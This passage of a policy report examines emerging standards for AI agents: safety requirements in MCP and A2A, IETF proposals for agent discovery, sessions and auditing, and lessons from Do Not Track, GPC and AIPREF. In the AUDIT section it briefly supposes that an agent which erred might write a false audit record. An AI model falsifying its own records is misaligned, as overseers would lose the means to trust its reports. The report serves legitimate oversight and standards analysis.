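The process can be quick when a maintainer backs the proposal. On 14 April 2026, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) proposed retiring three features, and the change was in the release of 28 July, 105 days later. Van Gent, a maintainer, wrote and sponsored the proposal, based on an idea from a meeting of core contributors. At ISO/IEC, the first national ballot on a draft alone takes 84 days.

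### The six safety properties in MCP and A2A

Both specifications use Bradner's capitalised key words. The table shows the main requirement level for each property.

| Property | MCP (July 2026) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clients and servers SHOULD name themselves in each message | An agent's public card must give its name; a signature on the card is optional |
| Limited and revocable authority | Authorisation is OPTIONAL; a server that supports it MUST check every token | Servers MUST authenticate every request; each server decides how to limit authority |
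| Human confirmation | Users SHOULD be able to refuse a tool call, and applications SHOULD ask them | An agent can pause a task to ask for authorisation |
| Auditable records | Clients SHOULD log tool use | No core operation for audit records |
| Ability to stop | The client SHOULD signal and the server SHOULD stop, but it MAY ignore the signal if the request cannot be cancelled | Cancelling a task is a core operation |
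| Tested limits on behaviour | Not covered | Not covered |

**Authority.** Authorisation is optional in MCP, although under the same specification servers MUST have "proper access controls". The specification does not define "proper", so an outsider would struggle to test the rule. The wording is much firmer for servers that support authorisation. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), these servers MUST refuse expired tokens and tokens issued for another service, so the shoe shop's server would have to refuse a token for the user's calendar. Asking for only the permissions a task needs is a recommendation (SHOULD).

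Much of this firm wording, including some of MCP's strictest safety requirements, depends on work by older standards bodies. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, the IETF's family of standards for giving software access without sharing a password. MCP clients MUST also support a specification that helps them find the right login server, published by the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards.

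A2A leaves more to each implementer. An early version on Google's site required A2A servers to authenticate every request but treated how clients get their credentials as out of scope. Version 1.0 lets an agent state which permissions each of its skills needs, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, says the protocol leaves the rest open because only the server can determine which data and actions a particular caller may use. That is a good reason not to standardise the permissions themselves, but a standard could still require every permission to expire.

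The software name in an MCP message is self-reported. The release post's example is "my-app", version 1.0. An impostor could send the same name, so requiring it (MUST) instead of recommending it (SHOULD) would add little security. A2A's optional signature is more useful because it lets a client confirm that an agent's card came from the domain listed on it.

Neither name shows which person an agent represents. Dylan Hobbs, an engineer at the identity company Vouched, made this point about MCP to a W3C community group in April 2026, as W3C CCG's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records. He demonstrated an add-on that let an agent browse a shop freely but blocked the checkout tool until the user had given approval on a separate page. The add-on also signs each call to create an audit trail. Vouched sells identity services, so it has an interest in such a requirement, but the demonstration shows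 that a server can enforce delegation for a single tool. Vouched has donated the design to a separate identity foundation, and MCP servers remain free to ignore it.

**Human confirmation.** In a June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification, the capitalised rules on tool calls and on asking before "sensitive operations" both use SHOULD. The overview also says "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives the key words their defined force only in capitals.

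The maintainers' stated reason is that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". No message can prove that a person read a prompt, but MCP uses MUST for other conduct that the server can't observe. For example, clients MUST keep the tokens that renew their access confidential in storage, and MUST distrust a tool's claims about its own behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. A consent rule could also use MUST, and a tester could run the host to see whether a prompt appears.

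A better argument for a SHOULD is practical. MCP covers weather lookups as well as payments, and a prompt before every call would annoy users and halt agents that work overnight. Approval rules may also discourage adoption. One of the retired features let servers request text from the host's language model, and Van Gent's proposal listed human approval among the complexities that had kept adoption of that feature low. The argument is weaker for sensitive operations, where an interruption is easier to justify, though a MUST there would first need a definition of "sensitive".

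A draft extension for sending files handles overnight work differently. The host gets the user's approval before a transfer, but if no user is present, "agent policy" determines whether the transfer goes ahead. The host's maker or the user's employer could write that policy, which would replace the user's decision.

**Records.** MCP's logging feature, which lets servers send log messages to clients, is another of the three features Van Gent proposed to retire. The stated reasons were that mature logging tools already exist, that the feature added complexity for little value, and that the specification should stay minimal. The feature will keep working for at least a year. Losing it matters little for safety, because it never provided a tamper-evident record of who approved what. But Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) found that OpenTelemetry, the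 main suggested replacement, had no stable version of its conventions for generative AI. Those conventions could describe what happened during an agent's run, but not the agent's identity for governance purposes or which policy applied to it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Cancellation* (2026) requires a web-based server to treat a disconnected client as having cancelled its request (a MUST), but only recommends what the server does next (a SHOULD). Cancelling ends only that request, and the agent can make another one a second later. To stop the agent itself, the user needs a control in the host, and MCP does not specify one.

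SecurityWeek described how attackers could overload servers by starting resource-intensive tasks with single requests and disconnecting immediately. Closing a connection therefore does not stop every long-running job. Tyk's *A2A protocol* lists cancellation among A2A's core operations, alongside sending a message and checking on a task.

Under the July text of the MCP specification, servers MUST validate inputs, sanitise outputs and limit how often clients can call a tool. Some critics overstate the specification's gaps. Mohiuddin, for example, wrote in an individual draft submitted to the IETF in June 2026 that it has no normative security requirements. The requirements in the July text mostly protect the computer systems involved, and the rules that protect the user's control over her agent are weaker.

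### The foundation's working groups

Four of the AAIF's seven working groups cover parts of the six properties, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*:

| Group | Aim | Employers of chair and co-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Identity & Trust | Portable identity for agents and rules for delegation | IBM, SAP |
| Security & Privacy | A benchmark for secure operation and methods of adversarial testing | Runlayer, Google |
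| Observability & Traceability | Tracing, audit and forensics across platforms | Cisco, Datadog |
| Governance, Risk & Regulatory Alignment | Risk classes and a mapping to laws such as the EU AI Act | IBM, JPMorgan Chase |

None of the Agentic AI Foundation's groups appears to have produced a requirement. In August 2026, the foundation's home page still described the groups by their aims, and the only joint work it mentioned was a glossary with a map of the field. If the security group wrote a test for agents, MCP's maintainers would have to adopt it through their own process before it bound anyone who claims to follow MCP.

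Outside the foundation, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS, approved *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* on 8 January 2026. The document advises implementers and does not change MCP's requirement levels.

### The charter of MCP's Agents group

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) use charters, as well as wording, to separate technical work from governance work. The protocol's *Agents Charter*, dated 4 August 2026, set up a working group led by Luca Chang of AWS and Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft. The group's main job was to finish Tasks, an extension for long-running jobs, and to decide whether agents need their own extension.

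The charter excludes general-purpose agent frameworks, including their internal choices about planning, memory, model selection and orchestration. The group may standardise how systems interact, but not the internals of a host or server. A message that cancels a task would be in scope, but a rule that the host must show a stop button, or a limit on how many steps an agent may plan without asking, probably would not be. The group may coordinate with others on authorisation, but none of its success criteria mentions safety. It needs the Core Maintainers' approval to widen its scope.

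By November, the project's blog described Chang as co-leader of a Tasks and Events Working Group and facilitator of an Agents Interest Group, so the maintainers seem to have split the work. In MCP's system, interest groups discuss problems and working groups write the solutions. Questions about agents in general may therefore now be further from becoming specification text.

### Adoption and control

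The main argument for this venue is that its protocols are widely used. In July 2026, the main software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but other figures also suggest wide use. In the MCP project's release post, the company Manufact said it hosts thousands of MCP servers, and the monitoring company Honeycomb said agents made nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, argues that companies choose open standards because fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale. NIST's agent initiative also supports open protocols.

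Developers also test the text in working software before each release, and the maintainers can tighten it in stages. For instance, when a client uses several login servers, an attacker can trick it into sending one server's login code to another. In the July version, login servers SHOULD include their own identity in each response, and clients MUST check it if it is there. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD to a MUST in a future version, which gives makers of login servers time to prepare. Meanwhile, clients that make the check are protected whenever a server includes its identity. The Core Maintainers could tighten the payment rule in the same way.

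Critics worry about who those maintainers are and whom they answer to. The companies that build agents fund the foundation, hold its guaranteed board seats and employ the chairs of its working groups. The people most exposed to an agent's mistakes, such as shoppers, small shop owners and workers whose employers deploy agents, have no reserved seat. Consumer groups and government agencies can join free as Associates and propose working groups, but they can't vote. At the ITU, by contrast, a single government can sometimes block a text.

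MCP's governance proposal gives membership to individuals, not companies, which it says should "prevent capture by any single organization". The MCP project also says maintainers should use the same contribution process as outsiders. These rules offer some protection against one dominant firm, since a maintainer who changes employer keeps the role. They help less when the firms agree. Engineers from competing firms such as AWS, Google and Microsoft may all prefer that confirmation remain a recommendation (SHOULD), because a requirement would force each of their employers to build the prompt and accept the lost sales.

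## Agent discovery, communication and auditing at the IETF

MCP already relies on the IETF for its login rules. In 2026, IETF participants proposed three working groups that would deal with agents directly. In the sneaker purchase, DAWN would standardise how the woman's agent finds the shop's agent, and agentproto would standardise how the two agents keep up a long exchange. AUDIT would standardise the records that show afterwards who asked for what.

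New work at the IETF usually starts with a BoF ("birds of a feather"), a session where participants discuss a draft charter and the chairs gauge support for it. The steering group then decides whether to create a working group. The IETF held a general BoF on agents in Shenzhen in March 2026. There, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Protocols*, proposed a single working group to cover calling services, sessions between agents, a human in the loop, and access tokens with limited powers. According to the notes in the IETF's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*, one participant complained that security had been removed as a topic, and the chairs encouraged presenters to cover it in their own talks.

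The work then split up. Aijun Wang's proposal on "dynamic multi-agent secured collaboration" (DMSC) got its own BoF in July, though that session was not meant to form a working group. Forkast, a news site, reported that it ended quietly.

### DAWN and the question of trust

The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the approved charter of the DAWN group, was last updated on 22 October. It limits the group to the "minimum public discovery information" about an AI resource: its type, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers. The charter names three settings. A shopper's phone could find the agents on a shop's local network, an employee's software could find the agents inside the company, and a customer's agent could look up the agents that a known domain, such as example.org, offers its customers.

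The group will consider building on DNS, the system that turns names like example.org into network addresses. The group's protocol has to protect the integrity of the information, so that an attacker can't replace the address of the shop's agent in transit. But the charter excludes both identity management for agents and methods for evaluating trust beyond that secure exchange.

At the proposal's Birds of a Feather (BoF) session in Vienna on 21 July, several people asked for trust to be included. According to the IETF minutes (2026), Muhammad Usama Sardar argued that some agents discovered at internet scale might be malicious, and Rachid Bouziane wanted to define trust before the discovery process. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, insisted on a narrow scope because he feared the group would try to "boil the ocean". Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable,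 while Eric Rescorla complained that the proposal tackled an easy problem and had "no plan to solve anything difficult".

Vyncke's side largely prevailed, though the three settings address part of Sardar's objection. He was worried about strangers on the open internet, which DAWN will not search. The shop's local network is a harder case because a shopper's phone could find an agent there that the shopper has no reason to trust, and DAWN's protocol would supply only the agent's address and a description of its services.

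Naveed Ihsanullah asked the group to list the identity and accountability properties that discovery depends on, and to say who is responsible for each, before it started on the protocol. The approved charter has the group work on both in parallel, and the group may hold back its architecture document until the protocol is stable.

Vyncke told the DAWN BoF that charter discussions could reach the IETF's steering group in October, and the approval came on that schedule. Forkast incorrectly reported in July that the IETF had declined to charter DAWN.

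### Agentproto and its polls

Agentproto's presenters, who came from Cisco, Huawei, Nokia, Alibaba and China Mobile, proposed a session protocol that would run beneath MCP and A2A and carry voice, text and large files as parts of one conversation. None of these companies has a guaranteed seat at the foundation that houses MCP.

One of the presenters' examples concerns stopping an agent. A user who has asked for a business trip changes her mind and says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the agent booking the hotel, perhaps through several companies, without affecting the flight. MCP can cancel a single request, but the presenters argued that common web protocols have no way to cancel one part of a job across several parties. Some engineers doubted that a new protocol was the answer. Mark Nottingham asked why it would be better than managing the conversation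 in the agents themselves, and Richard Barnes thought the problem might be one for applications to solve.

The BoF took place in Vienna on 23 July, with 368 people on the IETF attendance list. The chairs ended it with eight polls, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). Orie Steele, one of the chairs, used an AI agent to compile these draft minutes from the note-takers' text, the chat and the slides.

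| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
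| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The polls were not binding and nobody approved a charter that day, so Forkast was wrong to write that participants had "voted 154-51 to charter" the group. The chairs took the results to a mailing list, where the IETF confirms consensus, and invited changes to the charter.

The vote of 38 to 124 on scope is also ambiguous, because people could have voted "no" whether they wanted more safety properties or fewer. Some speakers wanted the group to do less. Brian Trammell asked for the smallest useful set of functions, and Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until someone had shown that agents can pass authorisation information around safely. Others wanted the group to do more. Pamela Dingle asked the charter's drafters to consider revocation, since a session is easy to start but hard to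 revoke, especially once the agent is no longer available.

The last two rows may matter more for agentproto's prospects. Many more people offered to work on documents (137) than to build the protocol (42). Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities to rebuild on an IETF protocol when theirs already manage sessions and context at scale. The minutes record no direct answer, though someone from the MCP project had proposed a change to the draft charter, which Dapeng Liu of Alibaba took as a sign of willingness to cooperate. If those communities don't adopt agentproto's standard, even a strict safety requirement in it would apply to few agents.

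It is unclear whether agentproto has since become a working group. DAWN's October charter names it among the groups DAWN will coordinate with, and the IETF agenda for a November session on AUDIT lists it as related work, but neither document gives its status.

### AUDIT's refusal and return

The leadership approved agentproto's request for a BoF on 11 June, according to the history of the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson filed a BoF request for AUDIT in May, but the history of the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows its status changing to "Declined" on 6 July, with no reason given.

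Overlap with other groups is one plausible explanation. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) lists six groups whose technology overlapped with the proposal. Thomas Fossati had warned of "quite a lot of overlap" and suggested showing the plan to the groups concerned, in a message quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026). The proposal may also have been too new. On 20 May its proponents described it as early work and asked for comments by that Friday, when they would decide whether to request a BoF.

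Hostility to accountability is a weaker explanation, because the leadership gave AUDIT a BoF at the next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. When the IETF refused on principle to work on wiretapping, it published its reasons.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, use a flight booking to explain what AUDIT is for. A user asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get a refund, she needs to know which of the three agents went wrong. The architecture has four types of record:

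- An interaction record captures what the user asked for and anything she approved or refused.
- A delegation record captures the authority that one agent passed to another, including its limits and expiry.
- An authorisation transition record captures a change in permissions, such as the user's approval of a higher fare or the withdrawal of an earlier permission.
- An action record captures what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the purchase of the ticket.

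Each party produces its own records, and each record carries a shared trace identifier and refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can put the records in order and find the step at which "cheap" was lost. AP2's signed receipts do something similar for a payment, and AUDIT would extend the idea to any chain of agents.

An agent that has made a mistake might also write a false record, so the design treats the agent as untrusted. It calls for a separate auditing service and offers two optional safeguards. Attestation supplies evidence of what software was running when a system made the record. A transparency log is a register that issues a receipt for each new entry and never changes old ones. Once the airline's record is in the log, the airline can't deny that the record existed or quietly replace it. Agents may instead keep their own records and exchange copies, but then an auditor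 has to trust the companies that run the agents more.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude, and that it doesn't address the alignment of the model behind the agent. It is designed for use after the event, so stopping a suspicious purchase while it is under way is out of scope, though the same records might make that possible.

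The records also create a privacy problem, because an identifier that links every step of one purchase could also link much of what a person does elsewhere. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking would show that she visited airline sites, but a full audit trail could also show why. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose logging only a cryptographic fingerprint of a conversation, encrypting identifiers for a particular auditor, and using different identifiers with different services when nobody needs to connect them. Even a fingerprint reveals that an interaction took place and when. AUDIT's consumer case therefore depends heavily on who may read the records, which is partly a matter of policy.

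The latest version of the architecture, dated 7 September, is still an individual draft that no working group has adopted, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless renewed. The San Francisco agenda gave the AUDIT BoF 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of its scope and charter, and barred presentations of solution drafts. The use cases covered consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and records of audio and text. Flanagan confirms that the BoF took place, but a BoF can't create a working group by itself.

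### What the charters leave out

A fourth group, Web Bot Auth, was chartered in 2025 and is writing standards that let a bot prove cryptographically to a website which company or product it belongs to. The table compares its charter, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), with DAWN's charter and the draft charters for agentproto and AUDIT. Agentproto's draft is in the BoF slides, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), and AUDIT's is in Birkholz's message.

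| Group | Main work | Explicitly out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| DAWN (approved) | Finding an agent and reading its basic public information | Identity management; trust management and evaluation; search across the wider internet |
| Agentproto (draft, July 2026) | Sessions between agents, tools and users; a framework that combines existing protocols | Agent behaviour, decision-making and planning; "behavioral security", except user confirmation at protocol level; user interfaces |
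| AUDIT (draft, May 2026) | Record formats, ways to pass audit information between systems, and advice on deployment | Auditing policies; compliance frameworks |
| Web Bot Auth (approved) | Proof of which company or product a bot belongs to | Reputation; authentication of the end user; a vocabulary for bots' intentions; agent-to-agent interfaces |

Most of these exclusions have good engineering reasons. If a group had to agree on what makes an agent trustworthy before it could publish a way to look up an address, it might never publish anything. AUDIT's exclusion leaves regulators in different countries free to set different rules for the same records. It also leaves open who must keep records, so a company could support AUDIT's formats and turn them on only for paying customers. The architecture does propose best-practice guidance on how long to keep records and what to remove from them,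 which AP2 leaves out.

Agentproto's clause on confirmation is the most ambiguous. The draft excludes preventing model hallucinations but includes user confirmation as a way to limit the damage. It also excludes user interfaces, so the group could define a message requesting the user's approval for a payment but not what the user sees on screen.

The rule "an agent MUST obtain confirmation before an irreversible payment" could be judged in or out of scope. An opponent could call it a standard for agent behaviour, which is excluded, while a supporter could cite the draft's plan for the framework document to describe the "confirmation and evidence requirements" for what agents do. A narrower rule would probably have a better chance, such as "if a shop's tool marks an action as irreversible, the agent's request MUST include proof of the user's approval." This rule concerns messages, and a tester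 could check it by sending a request without the proof.

However, several speakers wanted to cut the framework. Farrell suggested dropping it, Arnaud Taddei opposed it, and Trammell would have kept it only as a reference for terms. They had reasonable grounds. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed. Ted Hardie and Rosenberg supported keeping the proposed framework. If the group drops it to get its charter approved, the requirements for confirmation and evidence could be lost too, even if nobody objects to them.

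At the BoF, Altanai Bisht objected to the exclusion of "behavioral security". Bisht wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse such as fake calls and synthetic media, but did not expect it to solve deepfakes. Zaheduzzaman Sarker then said that passing context across boundaries was about traceability and accountability, which suggests that some of what Bisht wanted might fit within the session protocol. Suresh Krishnan of Cisco, one of the proposal's leaders, later said he expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent may do and how systems communicate that policy.

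Neither reply fully answers Bisht. OAuth deals with permission, and an agent with valid permission to make calls can still use a cloned voice. AUDIT is the natural place for audit signals, but its architecture is for investigations after the event, and an application can only cut off a fake call if it gets the signal during the call.

### What OAuth and WIMSE have taken up

Agentproto's draft charter assigns extensions for agent authorisation to OAuth and extensions for agent identity to the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group. A workload is a running piece of software, and WIMSE gives it credentials to prove its identity to other systems.

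Both groups already have much of the necessary technology. Kühlewind and Birkholz build on several drafts that the OAuth working group has adopted (an IETF draft's file name shows whether a working group has adopted it). One carries the details of a request along a chain of services, another helps pass identity and authority between organisations, and a third lets a service check whether a token has been revoked. These would help limit and withdraw an agent's authority, although OAuth did not design them only for agents.

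More specific work was less advanced in September. The architecture cites a proposal for labels that distinguish an AI agent from software operated by a human, and another for recording the full chain of parties that acted on a request, but both were still individual drafts. At the agentproto BoF, Kathleen Moriarty noted in the chat that OAuth had been found not to fit and that others had proposed alternatives.

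The OAuth group held online meetings in September, with more planned for October, on whether its long-standing assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean the group has accepted it.

WIMSE has adopted drafts on its general architecture, identifiers and credentials, and AUDIT treats an agent as a special kind of workload. The fit is imperfect because an agent can start other agents to do parts of a job. At the San Francisco meeting, OAuth and WIMSE discussed in a joint session the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. If a subagent buys the wrong shoes, the software's name won't show which copy placed the order. Flanagan points out that a service may not need the name of the person behind an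 agent, since the agent can prove its authority without it.

In a dispute, however, someone has to find that person or company. Ihsanullah told the agentproto BoF that OAuth and WIMSE provide running software with credentials that expire. An audit trail is useful only if it leads to someone who was responsible for the agent, and he asked which group would provide a lasting record of ownership. The minutes record no direct reply. In the chat, Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would help to assign legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Ownership is therefore a clearer gap than authorisation or identity, which have groups working on them.

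Trust and reputation have no assigned group either. DAWN excludes trust evaluation "during its initial phase" and leaves it to a possible future charter, either its own or another group's. Web Bot Auth excludes reputation without specifying who should handle it. A shop could use Web Bot Auth to confirm which company operates an agent trying to buy its sneakers, but it would have no IETF standard for finding out whether other shops had reported that company's agents for fraud. Private services could provide this information, each using its own criteria.

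## Do Not Track and the standards for web agents at the W3C

Most standards for AI agents are too new for us to know whether products will follow them, but Do Not Track (DNT), an older W3C project, has already ended. DNT was a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user. The W3C group behind it separated technical from governance work by writing one document on how a browser sends the request and another on what a site must do when it receives it. The group started on 8 September 2011 with a charter of less than 11 months and closed on 17 January 2019 without producing a standard.

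### What the signal asked for

*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the Do Not Track signals that browsers and sites exchange. A browser with the setting turned on adds "DNT: 1" to its requests. A 0 means that the user accepts tracking, and a browser whose user has made no choice sends nothing. The site can reply with a code, such as N if it does not track or D if it is disregarding the request. Fielding and Singer do not define the site's duties beyond this reply, but a site can link to whichever compliance rules it claims to follow.

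*Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) is one set of rules for how sites treat users who turn on Do Not Track (DNT). Suppose a woman with DNT on looks at sneakers in an online shop. The shop MAY record her visit and use it to choose what to show her, but MUST NOT share the data with an advertising network that the rules bar from collecting it. A network with an advert on the shop's page MUST NOT link this visit to her visits to other sites. The network may still collect data to limit how often she sees an advert, to bill advertisers, to detect fraud and to fix bugs, or for other purposes if she consents.

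Participants argued for years over what "tracking" meant. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data and give up only some uses of it, such as targeted adverts, while privacy advocates wanted limits on collection itself. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and privacy advocate who had co-written the original proposal, resigned over the dispute in July 2013, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, withdrew over it that September. By the end of 2014, four of the compliance document's five editors had left the role.

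Both documents ended up defining tracking as the collection of data about a user's activity across several contexts, and the use or sharing of that data outside the context it came from. Everything under one party's control counts as a single context. Three separate companies that combined a user's data from a search engine, a video site and an email service would therefore be tracking her, but a single company that owned all three would not be, as long as she could easily discover the common ownership.

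### The fight over the default

Fielding and Singer's text requires general-purpose browsers to leave DNT unset until the user makes a choice. It makes an exception for browsers that people pick for their privacy, such as the invented "SuperDoNotTrack".

In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn DNT on by default, and advertising groups objected. Fielding, a co-founder of the Apache web server project, then changed Apache's standard configuration to discard the signal from that browser. The change was titled "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

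Fielding's argument was practical, because sites were free to ignore the signal and had an excuse to do so if the user had not chosen it. But many people never change a default, so the rule also determined how many users DNT would cover. The technical document thus settled a governance question with a MUST for browsers, but it put no limit on what sites did with the data.

### How both documents ended

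In August 2015, the technical document became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C asks companies to try out a specification. According to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), all the major browsers had by then implemented the signal. In a survey that the search company DuckDuckGo published in 2019, 23 per cent of American adults said they used it. Few sites acted on it. Twitter, one of the best-known that did, stopped in 2017.

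The compliance document last appeared as a Candidate Recommendation in April 2016. Under W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), which took effect in January 2017, the group no longer planned to prescribe how sites should respect a user's preference, and would advance the compliance document only if enough sites implemented it. The group hoped instead that the signal could help sites comply with EU privacy law, and listed endorsement by some EU regulators as a "stretch goal".

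The group decided to close in October 2018. The W3C published the technical document on 17 January 2019 and the compliance document five days later, both as Notes, a status that implies no endorsement by its members. A draft of the closing statement blamed W3C members who had been unwilling to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer, the W3C's counsel, replied that sites, rather than members, had not shown enough willingness. The published statement cites insufficient deployment and a lack of planned support from browsers, third parties and "the ecosystem at large".

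Splitting the standard into two documents did affect the outcome. It let browser makers finish their part and offer a setting called Do Not Track years before anyone knew whether sites would respect it, and users could easily have thought the setting protected them. But a single document would probably not have worked either, because sites would have had the same reasons to ignore it. Although the compliance document was full of MUSTs, a site that ignored it broke no law and lost no customers it could identify, while a site that followed it gave up advertising revenue.

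### Global Privacy Control and the legal duty

In October 2020 a group of browser makers, publishers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control (GPC). As with DNT, the browser adds a line to its requests, in this case "Sec-GPC: 1", to signal that the user does not want the site to sell their personal data or share it with other companies for targeted advertising. Under California's privacy rules, covered businesses must treat such a signal as a valid opt-out, and about a dozen states now have similar requirements. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's allegations, which included ignoring GPC.

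California also allows a rough comparison between a legal duty to disclose and a legal duty to honour a signal. Since 2014 its law has required sites to disclose how they respond to DNT, but not to honour it. A site could comply by stating in its privacy policy that it ignored the signal, and many did. California's duty to honour GPC, which applied to many of the same companies, changed what some of them did with people's data.

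The legal duty probably explains most of the difference, but GPC had other advantages. GPC is a narrower request than DNT was, because a site may still collect data for its own use. Statutes already define "sell" and "share", the terms GPC relies on, so advertisers and privacy advocates didn't have to agree on a definition in a working group. Default settings have also caused less trouble. Brave and DuckDuckGo send GPC by default, but people choose those browsers for privacy, as with Fielding and Singer's hypothetical browser.

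Even with legal backing for GPC, not all businesses comply. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to be ignoring it. Browser support has also needed legislation, and a California law will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) became binding in California before the W3C's Privacy Working Group took up the specification. Do Not Track (DNT) gained some legal force after the W3C had given up on it. In 2023 a Berlin court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it ignored the DNT signal, because EU law lets people use automated means to object to data processing. A court or legislature can therefore use a finished message format years later, even if the companies it was written for rejected it.

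### AIPREF and its vocabulary

The IETF's AIPREF (AI Preferences) working group is working on a similar request, but here the website sends the signal and the AI company that collects its pages is supposed to act on it. In the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), a site that objects to AI training adds "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to the pages it serves or to robots.txt, the file where sites leave instructions for crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically).

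The August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has two categories:

- **train-ai** covers using content to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content.
- **search** covers applications whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them. Results must link to the original, excerpts must help users judge relevance, and summaries do not count as search.

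A site can allow or disallow each use, and if it does neither, its preference is "unknown". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless a contract provides otherwise. A recipe site that sent "train-ai=n, search=y" would ask chatbot makers not to train on its recipes but let search engines list them. A search engine could still train a ranking model on the recipes if it used the model only for search.

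Keller and Thomson do not address enforcement at all. They write that a company that receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, but they do not address how it should choose. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, adds that AIPREF does not authenticate crawlers, a task left to Web Bot Auth, or determine whether an AI system has respected a preference.

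IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) records an April meeting at which one participant wanted to keep a list of good reasons for overriding a preference, such as academic research and accessibility, because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise feel bound by every signal. Another replied that setting policy on internet access was beyond the group's charter. The August draft has no such list, so a university that wants to know whether it may disregard a publisher's refusal has to look to copyright law.

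### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The IETF chartered AIPREF on 7 January 2025 with a deadline of the end of August (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*). IETF minutes from that July still gave August as the target (IETF, 2025). The final call for comments went out in September, and several participants raised objections so basic that the group had to rethink its approach. The main objection, described in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their systems, so a publisher that refused "AI" might unintentionally disappear from search results.

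The group moved its deadline to August 2026 and rebuilt the vocabulary around purposes. By March, it had removed many of the contested terms, according to minutes published by the IETF (2026). It has since come close to agreeing on the categories for training and search. In November, after the new deadline had passed, Cooper (2026) reported in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group was still arguing over a third category, for AI systems that read a page to answer a user's question.

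Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic took a quicker route on 30 October 2026, when they announced plans to support an individual draft that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the same day. A robots.txt entry normally begins with a crawler's name, but in Kelley's draft it begins with a purpose, "__usage_ai-training", so a site can refuse training by every participating company without listing each crawler. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027, while OpenAI and Anthropic have set no date (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

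Anyone may submit such a draft, and Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper, a former IETF chair, expects this may not matter if the four largest search and AI providers all use it. AIPREF had spent nearly 22 months looking for rough consensus when the companies committed to Kelley's text, which the group had not yet discussed.

The companies also chose which part of AIPREF's work to use. Kelley borrowed the group's definition of AI training but offered no equivalent for search. Cooper notes, though, that two of the companies serve almost the entire web search market. This fits the sceptic's view that companies build what suits them whatever the forum decides. But the forum had some influence, since the definition they adopted came out of its debates.

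### How far the comparison with Do Not Track holds

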